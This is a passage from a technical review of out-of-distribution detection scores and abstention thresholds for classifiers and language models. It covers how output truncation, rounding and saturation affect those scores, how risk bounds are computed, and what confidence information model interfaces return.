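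They also prove that LogitGap accepts no more out-of-distribution inputs than the MSP does, but the proof requires softmax to divide the logits by a temperature above 2(K − 1). For 1,000 classes that is 1,998, far above the temperatures ordinarily used, so the evidence for LogitGap in ordinary use comes from experiments.

LogitGap also depends on output precision. With a gap of 13.5, a typical rejected class has about a millionth of the top class's probability. Most interfaces that round probabilities would return zero for that class, and zero has no logarithm. Log-probabilities rounded to two decimals therefore preserve LogitGap far better than probabilities rounded to four decimals.

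### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

Among the scores that read features, Mahalanobis uses the distance to the nearest class average:

D = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by the covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where familiar inputs vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input 3 units from the average on the first feature scores 9, while an input 10 units from the average on the second scores 1.

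The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data. It assumes nothing about the shape of each class, but it requires storing the training features or a sample of them. Both scores need the new input's features and a reference set, so they are easiest to compute inside the provider's system.

Models with at least as many classes as features are an exception. If their last layer loses no information, the Mahalanobis distance is the same on the logits as on the features, so a caller with every unrounded logit and enough labelled reference inputs could in principle compute the score exactly. Returning log-probabilities instead of logits removes at most one direction. This method depends on the same linear structure as the attacks that recover a model's last layer, so a provider that blocks those attacks by truncating outputs or adding noise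 also blocks this method.

The table collects the scores.

| Score | Formula | Suggests an unfamiliar input when | Lowest sufficient access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | p₁ | Low | Top probability |
| Maximum logit | z₁ | Low | Top logit |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z_i) | High | All logits, or the top logit and its probability |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i ln p_i | High | All probabilities |
| GEN | Σ p_i^0.1 (1 − p_i)^0.1 over the top M | High | Top M probabilities |
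| LogitGap | z₁ minus the average of z₂ to z_N | Low | Top N logits or log-probabilities |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class average, scaled by the covariance | High | Features, or all logits if there are at least as many classes as features; reference data |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the k-th closest training input | High | Features; stored training features |

### Truncated logits and truncated probabilities

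Which OOD scores a caller can compute depends on whether the top-k scores are normalised probabilities or raw logits. Raw logits keep the overall level of the outputs, but the caller can't tell what the exponentiated logits of the omitted classes add up to.

Suppose a model with 1,000 classes has a top logit of 10, a second of 8, and 998 others at 4. The 998 other classes are individually unlikely but together more probable than the top class, and the true MSP is 0.28. A caller who receives only the logits 10 and 8 and applies softmax to them gets 0.88. Since no hidden logit can exceed 8, the caller can bound the true MSP between 0.007 and 0.88 and the energy between −14.9 and −10.1, but these ranges are too wide to be much use for setting a threshold.

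The ranges are usually narrower with normalised probabilities, because the caller knows the total probability of the hidden classes. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, a caller who sees only the top two probabilities can place the entropy between 0.56 and 0.60, and the true value is 0.595. If the hidden 5.7% could be spread over 998 classes instead of two, the upper end would rise to 0.95.

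| Score | From the top k raw logits | From the top k normalised probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Range only | Exact |
| Maximum logit | Exact | Impossible |
| Energy | Range only | Impossible |
| Entropy | Range only | Range only |
| GEN | Range only | Exact if k is at least M |
| LogitGap | Exact if k is at least N | Exact if k is at least N |

A caller who receives raw top-k logits should use the maximum logit or LogitGap, rather than apply softmax to the visible logits and treat the result as the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

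### How many classes to keep

Truncation can improve LogitGap. Liang and colleagues tested it with CLIP on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on a subset of 100, varying the number of logits in the average. The table gives the mean FPR@95 (lower is better) over three sets of images of objects outside the known classes.

| Logits kept | 1,000 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| A few | 82.5% | 75.9% |
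| About 10% | 74.9% | 46.3% |
| About 20% | 75.2% | 44.2% |
| About 50% | 76.2% | 45.2% |
| All or nearly all | 78.9% | 50.3% |
| *MSP, for comparison* | 78.8% | 49.9% |
| *Maximum logit, for comparison* | 77.5% | 46.7% |

When LogitGap included every class, it did no better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so its whole improvement came from leaving out the very unlikely classes. The logits of those classes overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so averaging them in adds noise. But on the 1,000-class test, LogitGap was worse than the MSP when it used only a few logits, so a caller who receives only five of the 1,000 scores would do better to use the MSP.

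Liang and colleagues recommend keeping 20% of the classes when there are many and 50% when there are only 10 or 20. They also describe a way to choose the number of classes to keep, N, from 100 familiar images. They imitate unfamiliar inputs by mixing the features of images from different classes and adding noise, then pick the N that best separates these from the familiar images. For 1,000 classes this gave 88, close to the 90 to 110 that tuning on real unfamiliar images would have given. The procedure needs the network's features, which callers rarely have, but the 20% rule performed almost as well, with an average FPR@95 of 75.2% compared with 74.9% for the procedure.

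Dropping the tail doesn't help every score. In a test on recordings of everyday sounds with 25 known and 25 unknown classes, applying the same top-5 cut to the MSP raised its FPR@95 from 26.4% to 27.9%. LogitGap with five logits reached 17.5%, and GEN reached 24.1%. The benefit seems to come from combining truncation with a score that gives unlikely classes a lot of weight.

### What each access level costs in practice

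Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, compared scores at several access levels on the same model, the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. They used five image datasets, splitting the classes of three into known and unfamiliar ones and taking the unfamiliar classes for the other two from a related dataset. They also tested MixDiff, which sends extra queries to try to make up for missing information.

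Suppose a classifier that knows buses but not trains confidently labels a photograph of a train "bus". MixDiff blends the photograph with an unrelated picture, such as a camel, by taking a weighted average of the pixels, and runs the model on the blend. It also blends several real bus photographs with the same camel picture, runs the model on those blends, and averages the outputs. It then computes an ordinary score, such as entropy, from the output for the blended train and from the averaged output for the blended buses, and subtracts one score from the other. After repeating this with other pictures and weights, it adds a multiple of the average difference to the train photograph's original score.

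The idea is that blending weakens whatever made the train look like a bus faster than it weakens the features of an actual bus. Lee and colleagues checked this with maps of the image regions that most influenced CLIP's output. For unfamiliar images that had received high confidence scores, blending changed the map for the wrongly predicted class more than the map for the true class.

The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets.

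| Access level | Score | Alone | With MixDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Energy | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Logits | Maximum logit | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Probabilities | MSP | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| Probabilities | Entropy | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Label only | None (random guessing) | 49.8% | 63.2% |

Entropy, which needs only probabilities, beat both scores that need logits. The differences were small compared with the variation between choices of known classes, which was often 2 or 3 points, so losing the logits seems to have done no measurable harm here. The same held for text. The MSP, maximum logit, energy and entropy all averaged 89.4% at spotting requests outside the known categories, across four datasets of requests to chatbots and similar systems.

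Among the scores that need no extra queries, MCM did best in the image test, at 89.6%. MCM is the MSP computed after dividing the logits by a temperature suited to CLIP. Temperature scaling can be done with a complete list of unrounded probabilities, although Lee and colleagues treat it as requiring logits. Each ln p_i differs from the logit z_i by the same constant, which cancels when softmax is applied after the division.

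When the model returns only labels, MixDiff compares labels instead of scores. For each blend, it calculates the share of blended bus photographs that received the same label as the blended photograph. A low share suggests that the photograph is unfamiliar. The result, 63.2%, is better than guessing but far below the 87.5% that a single probability provides with no extra queries.

The number of extra queries per input is the number of auxiliary pictures times the number of blending weights, so ten pictures and three weights require 30. Five reference photographs per class would take another 150 queries for each class, or 150,000 for a 1,000-class model, although a caller who keeps the auxiliary pictures fixed makes these queries only once. Lee and colleagues found that as few as two extra queries per input improved entropy-based detection on CIFAR-100. When they scored only the blended input,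 without comparing it with the reference photographs, the average AUROC was 89.0%, no better than entropy alone.

A provider may also object to MixDiff queries. They resemble those of the label-only attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, so a system that looks for such attacks might flag them.

None of this protects against someone who deliberately alters an unfamiliar image to look familiar to the model. On CIFAR-10, such changes cut the AUROC of entropy from 90% to 14%, and adding MixDiff raised it only to 32%.

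### Does any of these scores measure unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues argue that scores computed from logits or probabilities measure uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether the input is unfamiliar. If they are right, callers would still lack what they need to detect unfamiliar inputs even if a provider returned every logit.

Uncertainty about an image's label doesn't always mean that the image is unfamiliar. Logit-based scores barely separated familiar photographs of several objects from unfamiliar images, because such photographs may have more than one correct label. An unfamiliar image can also produce a confident label. The scores did about as well as chance on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes.

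Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model that classifies the relationship between two sentences. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own test data, but its uncertainty scores had an FPR@95 above 95% on sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, and random guessing gives 95%. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it seems because SNLI uses the same task and labels. The model may well answer many of those pairs correctly, in which case accepting them does no harm. The FPR@95 was also above 92% on a dataset built from questions and possible answers, which the model's labels do not fit.

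Feature-based scores also have problems. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Even when the features contain the necessary information, the score doesn't single out the directions in feature space that carry it. Restricting Mahalanobis to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

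Adding a class for "anything else" during training ran into the same difficulty. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice.

How much the objection matters depends on what happens to a flagged input. If a person reviews every flagged input, confusing an ambiguous photograph with an unfamiliar one wastes some reviewing time but doesn't let an error through. Confusing the model's mistakes on familiar inputs with unfamiliar inputs does equally little harm. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined networks trained on partly mislabelled data and found that 93% of their errors on familiar inputs were low-confidence, and that these errors overlapped with unfamiliar inputs in energy. Energy is therefore poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a system meant to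 defer both kinds of input loses little by using it. The distinction matters more if the flags have another purpose, such as deciding when to collect new training data. Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs remain a danger in any case.

Some of the bad results also come from bad tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. But the paper doesn't reject the argument by Li and colleagues, and it also finds a gap between detectors that have seen only familiar data and a classifier that has seen both familiar and unfamiliar data.

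Li and colleagues argue convincingly that no score can detect a difference the network never learned. So when a score fails on a particular kind of input, asking the provider for more precise outputs may not fix it.

### Which scores do best

Liang and colleagues compared several scores on image and sound classifiers. Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC (higher is better), followed by the average FPR@95 (lower is better). A dash means they did not report that combination.

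| Model and familiar data | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN | LogitGap | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 / 37.2 | 89.9 / 48.2 | 90.0 / 48.3 | 90.3 / 41.0 | 90.6 / 34.9 | 87.9 / 38.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.6 / 57.4 | 80.1 / 56.3 | – | – | 80.3 / 55.4 | 65.8 / 76.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.6 / 49.1 | 84.3 / 50.1 | 84.0 / 50.5 | – | 84.7 / 47.6 | – |
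| CLIP, ImageNet | 77.2 / 78.8 | 77.0 / 77.5 | 74.8 / 81.6 | – | 79.2 / 75.2 | – |
| CLAP, everyday sounds | 94.9 / 26.4 | 92.3 / 40.6 | 91.8 / 42.1 | 95.6 / 24.1 | 96.2 / 17.5 | – |

LogitGap came first in every row, and energy never beat the MSP by more than a fraction of a point on either measure. These comparisons come from the paper that introduced LogitGap, so they may favour it. On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs of the MSP and energy differ by 0.2 points, but their FPR@95 values differ by 11 points, so scores with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at the threshold a system uses.

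The best-performing score differs between benchmarks, partly because they contain different kinds of unfamiliar input. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about AUROC, which depends on both the quality of the score and the type of change in the data.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the training data. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network that builds up its features from small patches of the image, and on a vision transformer, which splits the image into pieces and relates each piece to all the others. They counted scores as tied for best when a statistical test found no significant difference between them.

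Probability-based scores such as MSP and GEN were best on both models at detecting misclassified familiar images. On the convolutional network, energy and maximum logit were best at detecting unfamiliar images close to the training data, while the best scores for images far from it were mostly feature-based. On the vision transformer, the best scores for unfamiliar images at middle and far distances were mainly feature-based, including several that measure how poorly a simplified description of the familiar features fits the new input.

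These results are less encouraging for callers than those of Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues. A caller who sees only probabilities has the best tools for catching ordinary mistakes, but may do worse on unfamiliar inputs than a provider who can read logits and features. Which result applies depends on the model. Even two versions of one score can perform very differently. On 47 ImageNet models, a Mahalanobis score with normalised features was best in 34% of comparisons, and the original version in 6%.

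Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a new model, based on how tightly its features cluster by class and how well the last layer's weights line up with those clusters. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. Compared with always using the best single score, the predicted shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. On vision transformers and on the 47 ImageNet models, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. Only a provider could use the method, because it needs the training features and the last layer's weights. A caller has to compare the available scores on examples of the unfamiliar inputs the system is likely to meet.

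## Setting an abstention threshold when scores are coarse

An abstention threshold is the confidence score below which a system passes a case to a person. To set it, the operator usually starts with a score that tends to rank right answers above wrong ones and a limit on selective risk, the error rate among answered cases. The operator then finds the lowest threshold that meets the limit on labelled cases held out from training. Because those cases are only a sample, the operator also calculates how high the true risk could be and raises the threshold if that exceeds the limit.

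Rounding gives some cases equal scores, and a threshold can't separate them, so the system has to answer all of them or none. The risk calculation remains valid, but coverage (the share of cases the system answers) falls, and sometimes no usable threshold is left. Rescaling the scores helps only if done before rounding, when it avoids much of the loss.

### Chow's rule and risk limits

C. K. Chow worked out the cheapest rule for pattern recognition in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs c, and the model's answer is right with probability p. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer when

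p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a review, c is 0.1 and the system should answer when p is at least 0.9. This rule requires p to be a true probability. If a model is right only 80% of the time when it gives a score of 0.95, the system will answer cases it should send for review.

Choosing a threshold by expected cost requires a cost for errors and a cost for abstaining. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that these are often hard to specify, and give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead fix a tolerable risk and look for the highest coverage that keeps the risk within that limit. This only requires the score to rank cases well, and most later work has followed them.

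### What a tie costs

Suppose a provider rounds its top probability to one decimal, and an operator has 1,000 labelled cases and a risk limit of 3%.

| Rounded score | Cases | Errors | Coverage down to this level | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 220 | 24 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 30 | 94% | 7.0% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 24 | 100% | 9.0% |

A threshold of 1.0 gives 60% coverage at 2.0% risk. The next possible threshold is 0.9, which also accepts all 220 cases scored 0.9 and raises the risk to 36/820, or 4.4%.

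Unrounded scores would rank those 220 cases. If the 140 highest-scoring cases include 10 of the 24 errors, a threshold just below them accepts 740 cases with 22 errors, a risk of just under 3%. Coverage is then 74%, and 260 cases go to people, compared with 400 under rounding. The rounded system makes 10 fewer errors, but the 3% limit allows for those errors.

Coarse scores also raise the total cost under Chow's rule. Suppose a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, so the rule rejects cases with an error rate above 10%. The second level has an error rate of 10.9%, so the rule rejects the whole level, and the total cost is 520, from 400 reviews and 12 errors. With the finer order, the rule could accept the better 140 cases in that level, whose error rate is 7.1%, and the total cost would be 480.

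When scores are tied, it also matters whether the code accepts a score equal to the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv accept it, while Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in the follow-up paper *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, accept only scores above the threshold. With unrounded scores, the choice affects one case. In the example, with a threshold of 0.9, accepting scores equal to the threshold gives 82% coverage at 4.4% risk, while rejecting them gives 60% coverage at 2.0% risk.

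### The risk-coverage curve and its area

Rounding the score reduces the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage, to a few points (four in the example). Geifman and colleagues report that a network trained on CIFAR-100 has a risk of about 29% when it answers everything and 6% when it answers only the more confident half. A score that ranked every wrong answer below every right one would bring the risk to zero at 71% coverage.

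Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the risk. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a stricter threshold can't increase the risk if less confident answers are always at least as likely to be wrong as more confident ones. Real scores can break this condition among the most confident answers. In a test by Luo and colleagues on medical exam questions, as coverage shrank, one model's risk fell to about 15% and then rose again.

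The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. Sort the N cases from most to least confident and let R_k be the error rate among the first k. Then

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

Suppose five answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates among the top one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, and their mean, the AURC, is 0.197. The best possible order, with both wrong answers last, gives 0.130. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum from the actual AURC to get the excess AURC, here 0.067, which is the part due to the model's ranking rather than its accuracy.

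Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, rescale the excess so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 a random one. They tested models that identify molecules from mass spectra, a task so hard that their ensemble's first choice was right only 13% of the time. The ensemble's plain confidence still scored 0.37, close to the 0.35 of the best uncertainty measure they tried. Distances from the training data scored about 0.98, hardly better than chance.

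The AURC formula assumes that no two cases share a score. If some do, the result depends on how the software sorts them. A useless score that gives every case the value 1.0 would have a perfect AURC if the data file listed the right answers first. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, avoids this by using the expected risk when tied cases are randomly ordered. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) gets nearly the same result by averaging over 50 random orders, because a yes/no flag split its 300 problems into groups of 221 and 79. AURC also depends on how much of the curve is included. The model solved 63% of those problems, so a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.08 over the whole curve but about 0.01 if the area stops after the first 221 problems.

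AURC also gives great weight to the most confident errors, because an error ranked first counts in every R_k. Among 1,000 cases, it adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error ranked in the middle. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) found a case on CIFAR-10 in which a few such errors, on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, led to a better AURC for the model with lower accuracy and worse ranking. An operator with a fixed limit is better off comparing models by their coverage at that limit.

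### Bounding the true risk

A threshold that just meets the limit on held-out cases will often fail to meet it on new ones. Luo and colleagues wanted 75% accuracy on the medical questions and chose each model's threshold on 1,272 validation questions. One model reached 81.0% on the 1.7% of questions above its threshold, but only 72.2% on the test set. The 81.0% comes from about 21 answers, 4 of them wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 38%.

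The standard remedy is an upper bound on the true risk. If the system accepts m held-out cases and k of them are wrong, the bound b solves

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk were b. Setting it equal to a small δ, such as 5%, gives the highest risk that the data don't rule out, called the Clopper-Pearson bound.

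The top level in the example has 12 errors in 600 cases, an observed risk of 2.0%. Its bound is 3.2%, which is too high to guarantee a risk of at most 3% with 95% confidence. The rounded score has no stricter threshold, so its guaranteed coverage is zero. An unrounded score could allow one. If its top 400 cases had 4 errors, their bound would be 2.3% and the system could still answer 40% of cases. More labelled data would also help, since 24 errors in 1,200 cases give the same observed risk but a bound of 2.8%.

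Trying several thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the calculation has to allow for the number tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), sorts the held-out cases by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the bound there is below the limit, the algorithm moves to a lower threshold, and otherwise to a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps, and each step uses δ/13 in place of δ, so the chance of any bound failing stays below δ.

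On CIFAR-10, with δ at 0.1%, SGR with a risk limit of 1% gave 78.6% coverage and a risk of 0.92% on fresh images. A limit of 5% gave 96.0% coverage and a risk of 4.86%. The guarantee behind these coverages looks weaker than stated. For the 1% limit, the paper reports a bound of 0.99% from about 31 errors in 3,900 accepted images, but a true risk of 0.99% would produce that few errors about one time in eight, far more often than the 0.1% that δ allows. The paper's own formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, so the method is sound, but an operator who applies it correctly should expect lower coverage than reported.

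Several papers from 2026 refine the calculation. Gogulapati fixes 21 candidate thresholds per score on separate data, before looking at any calibration labels, and then divides δ by the number of rules under test. Five scores and three calibration set sizes made 315 rules. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 5% limit and 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 84.8% of test images with an observed error rate of 2.05%. The error rate is well below the limit because the guarantee has to hold with high confidence. With only 250 calibration images, the method couldn't certify any threshold for a score based on feature distance or for a combination of three scores, because under this correction even a rule that makes no errors has to accept at least 171 images to certify 5%. These results come from one network and one dataset.

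*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and checking it once, at the full δ, on another. A single check at 95% confidence needs only 59 error-free cases to certify an error rate of at most 5%, but the operator must split the labelled data and cannot try again if the check fails.

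Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compared the Clopper-Pearson bound with the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted cases. For 12 errors in 600 cases, the Hoeffding bound is 7.0% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 3.2%. In their tests on trivia questions with a 5% limit, one language model had no certifiable threshold under Hoeffding in any of 100 random splits of the data. Under Clopper-Pearson, it had one in 96 of the splits and answered 39% of the questions on average. They rightly treat "unattainable" as a valid result, because no threshold can meet a limit that the model and its score can't support.

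The theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds, but the paper's code uses the full δ and tries every score in the calibration data. The paper's justification is fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. The published algorithm instead continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes, so the proof doesn't cover it. One model passed a 5% check in only 14 of 100 splits, and its average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

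*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the guarantees to systems that jointly set an abstention threshold and a threshold on the output. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses selective risk, which can rise as well as fall as the threshold increases.

An auditor may face the reverse problem of refuting a vendor's claim that some threshold achieves, say, 90% coverage with at most 10% errors. This requires showing that every permitted rule fails. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) shows that the auditor can test each rule at the full confidence level and reject the claim only if all fail. No correction for multiple tests is needed, because if the claim is true, at least one rule satisfies it, and the auditor can falsely reject the claim only if the test of that rule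 is wrong. A wider choice of rules still requires more data. If the vendor may combine up to K separate score ranges, the number of labelled cases needed grows roughly as K(1 − κ)/(κγ²), where κ is the promised coverage and γ is the margin by which the claim is false. In the paper's simulations with K = 4, the part of this number due to the choice of rules was 4.4 times smaller at 90% coverage than at 50%.

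All these guarantees hold for rounded scores, as long as the rounding is the same in calibration and use. They also require future cases to resemble the held-out ones, so they don't apply to unfamiliar inputs.

### How coarse real scores are

Ties can also occur without rounding by the provider. Many operators ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, and models tend to reuse a few values. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured how many thresholds such scores offer. They ran nine language models on three yes/no tasks: questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and biomedical questions. They dropped two model-dataset pairs with unreadable answers, which left 25.

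They counted acceptance levels, the distinct confidence values at which a threshold can separate cases. A "yes" with confidence 0.9 and a "no" with confidence 0.9 count as one level, because a threshold accepts both or neither. Stated confidence had between 1 and 13 levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of the cases shared the most common level, close to the share in the worked example.

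| Score | Calls per case | Acceptance levels | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | Median 6 | 58% of cases on the commonest level |
| Token log-probabilities (two models) | 1 | 24 to 91 | 65% to 94% of cases above 0.99 |
| Token log-probabilities, rescaled (two models) | 1 | 46 to 91 | Not reported |
| Ten sub-questions, combined by regression | 10 | Median 228 | 3% of cases on the commonest level |

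Stated confidence still ranked the cases well, so measuring ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. Its ranking score averaged 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of "yes" cases from "no" cases.

Log-probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" ranked the cases slightly better still. Most of these scores were so close to 1 that a fixed set of thresholds, spaced 0.005 apart, couldn't separate them. For GPT-4o-mini, the highest coverage within a 5% risk limit was between 0% and 5%, depending on the task. After Sun and colleagues rescaled the scores, it was between 63% and 75%. The rescaling didn't change the order of the cases, so a system that stored exact scores and thresholds would have reached the higher coverage without it.

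Asking the model repeatedly produced many more score levels. In one version, the model answered ten narrower questions about each case, and a regression fitted on labelled examples combined the answers. In another, it answered ten paraphrases of the original question. The sub-questions gave a median of 228 levels on test sets of about 300 cases, but they ranked cases better than stated confidence in only 4 of 25 pairs. The paraphrases did so in 9. Mostly weak models gained. Measured by AURC, stated confidence was better in 12 pairs and the sub-question score in 10. Making ten calls therefore gives finer control over the threshold more reliably than it improves decisions.

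Asking the model for three decimals worsened ranking in all six pairs tested, apparently because the extra digits were noise. In one pair, ranking performance fell from 0.936 to 0.580 on a measure where guessing gives about 0.62 to 0.66.

The study's tasks were all binary and in English, with 62% to 66% "yes" cases, so the counts may differ for tasks with many classes or rare events. Only two of the nine models returned log-probabilities, so rescaling them, though the easiest fix, has the least evidence behind it of the main findings. The coverage figures are best cases because they use the threshold that worked best on the test data.

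### Saturation

Rounding distorts scores near 1 the most. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.9992 and 0.9968. Both round to 1.00, although the second answer is four times as likely to be wrong if the probabilities are accurate. Their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 7.13 and 5.74, which still differ when rounded to one decimal.

Rescaling has to come before rounding. Dividing the log-odds by 4 and converting back turns the two probabilities into 0.856 and 0.808, which round to 0.86 and 0.81. If the provider rounds first, both scores are 1.00 and no formula can separate them. In the test by Luo and colleagues, one model often stated a confidence of 1.0, but only 66.6% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds in this way, lowered the 1.0 to 0.62, but the accuracy of those answers stayed at 66.6%, and the 75% target was still out of reach.

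Log-probabilities alone don't solve this problem. They spread out small probabilities but not those near 1: ln 0.9992 is −0.0008 and ln 0.9968 is −0.0032, and both round to 0.00 at two decimals. A provider that wants to return few digits could send the log-odds, or the chance of error 1 − p to two significant figures (0.00080 and 0.0032). It could also send each score's percentile among a fixed set of reference cases. If the percentiles are grouped into twenty equal levels and new cases resemble the reference set, each level holds about 5% of cases, so ties reduce coverage by at most about 5 points.

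The same loss can happen before a provider rounds anything, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 becomes exactly 1. In the 16-bit format, the margin is about 0.00024, which corresponds to log-odds of 8.3, not far above the first answer in the example. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that once the top probability is rounded to 1, raising the top logit further does not change the output.

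*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured the effect on vision transformers, which often produce very confident outputs. With the default 32-bit softmax, the AUROC for spotting errors fell by 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% on a set of ImageNet photographs. The recommended fix is to convert the logits to 64-bit precision, or divide them by a temperature, before applying softmax. With more than two classes, a temperature can also change how cases rank by confidence, so it needs checking on held-out data.

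### Signs of a degraded threshold, and remedies

An operator can find most of these problems by counting the distinct scores in the held-out data and looking at the errors at each score.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One value holds a large share of the cases | Rounding, or a model that states only a few values | More digits, token log-probabilities, or several queries combined |
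| That value is 1.00 | Saturation | Log-odds or 1 − p, calculated before rounding |
| Observed risk is well below the limit, but the next threshold exceeds it | A large tied level at the limit | Random tie-breaking, or a second score for that level |
| The top level's error rate is above the limit | Confident errors | A better score or model, since no threshold will work |
| Observed risk meets the limit, but the upper bound doesn't | Too few labelled cases | More held-out cases, or a looser limit |
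| AURC changes when the data are in a different order | Software that breaks ties by file order | Averaging over random orders |
| Coverage jumps although the inputs haven't changed | A new model version or rounding rule | A new threshold from fresh held-out cases |

Random tie-breaking recovers part of the lost coverage without any new information. In the worked example, the system could answer a random third of the 220 cases on the second level. That adds about 73 cases and 8 errors, for 67% coverage at just under 3% risk, compared with 60% coverage for the rounded score alone and 74% for the unrounded score. The risk guarantee still holds if the operator gives each held-out case a random number in advance and treats it as extra decimals of the score.

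Randomizing can treat two people with identical scores differently, which may be hard to defend in medicine or lending. Someone who gets a referral could also resubmit the case, hoping for a different draw, unless the system derives the random number from a secret key and the case itself. Randomizing can't reduce expected loss under Chow's rule, because every case in the level has the same expected loss and the same best choice. The gain may be small in practice. When Sun and colleagues added random noise to stated confidences, coverage within their risk limit stayed the same in 17 of 18 pairs.

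A second score can do better if it helps distinguish the tied cases. The operator could make ten extra queries only for cases at the score level that straddles the limit, which in the example means 2,200 calls instead of 10,000. Repeated queries often made the ranking worse for strong models, so the combined score needs its own test on held-out cases.

A threshold chosen on full-precision scores shouldn't be reused on rounded ones. With a threshold of 0.96, a case scoring 0.951 should go to a person, but after rounding to one decimal its score becomes 1.0 and it passes. With a threshold of 0.92, a case scoring 0.94 should pass, but its score becomes 0.9 and it goes to a person. The first mistake raises risk and the second lowers coverage, and neither produces an error message.

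## Abstaining with a language model that returns few or no probabilities

An abstention threshold needs a confidence score, which the interfaces to the newest language models often don't return. If an interface returns log-probabilities for about ten tokens at each position, a caller can compute a usable score from a single answer. If it returns only text, the caller can ask the same question ten to thirty times and measure how often the answers agree, but this has had mixed results. A developer who controls training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which requires no scores, but the share of questions the model answers is then largely fixed. All these methods miss errors that a model makes confidently and consistently.

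### What the interfaces return

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the working that a model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so callers of these models get no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but turning reasoning off may lose more accuracy than abstention recovers.

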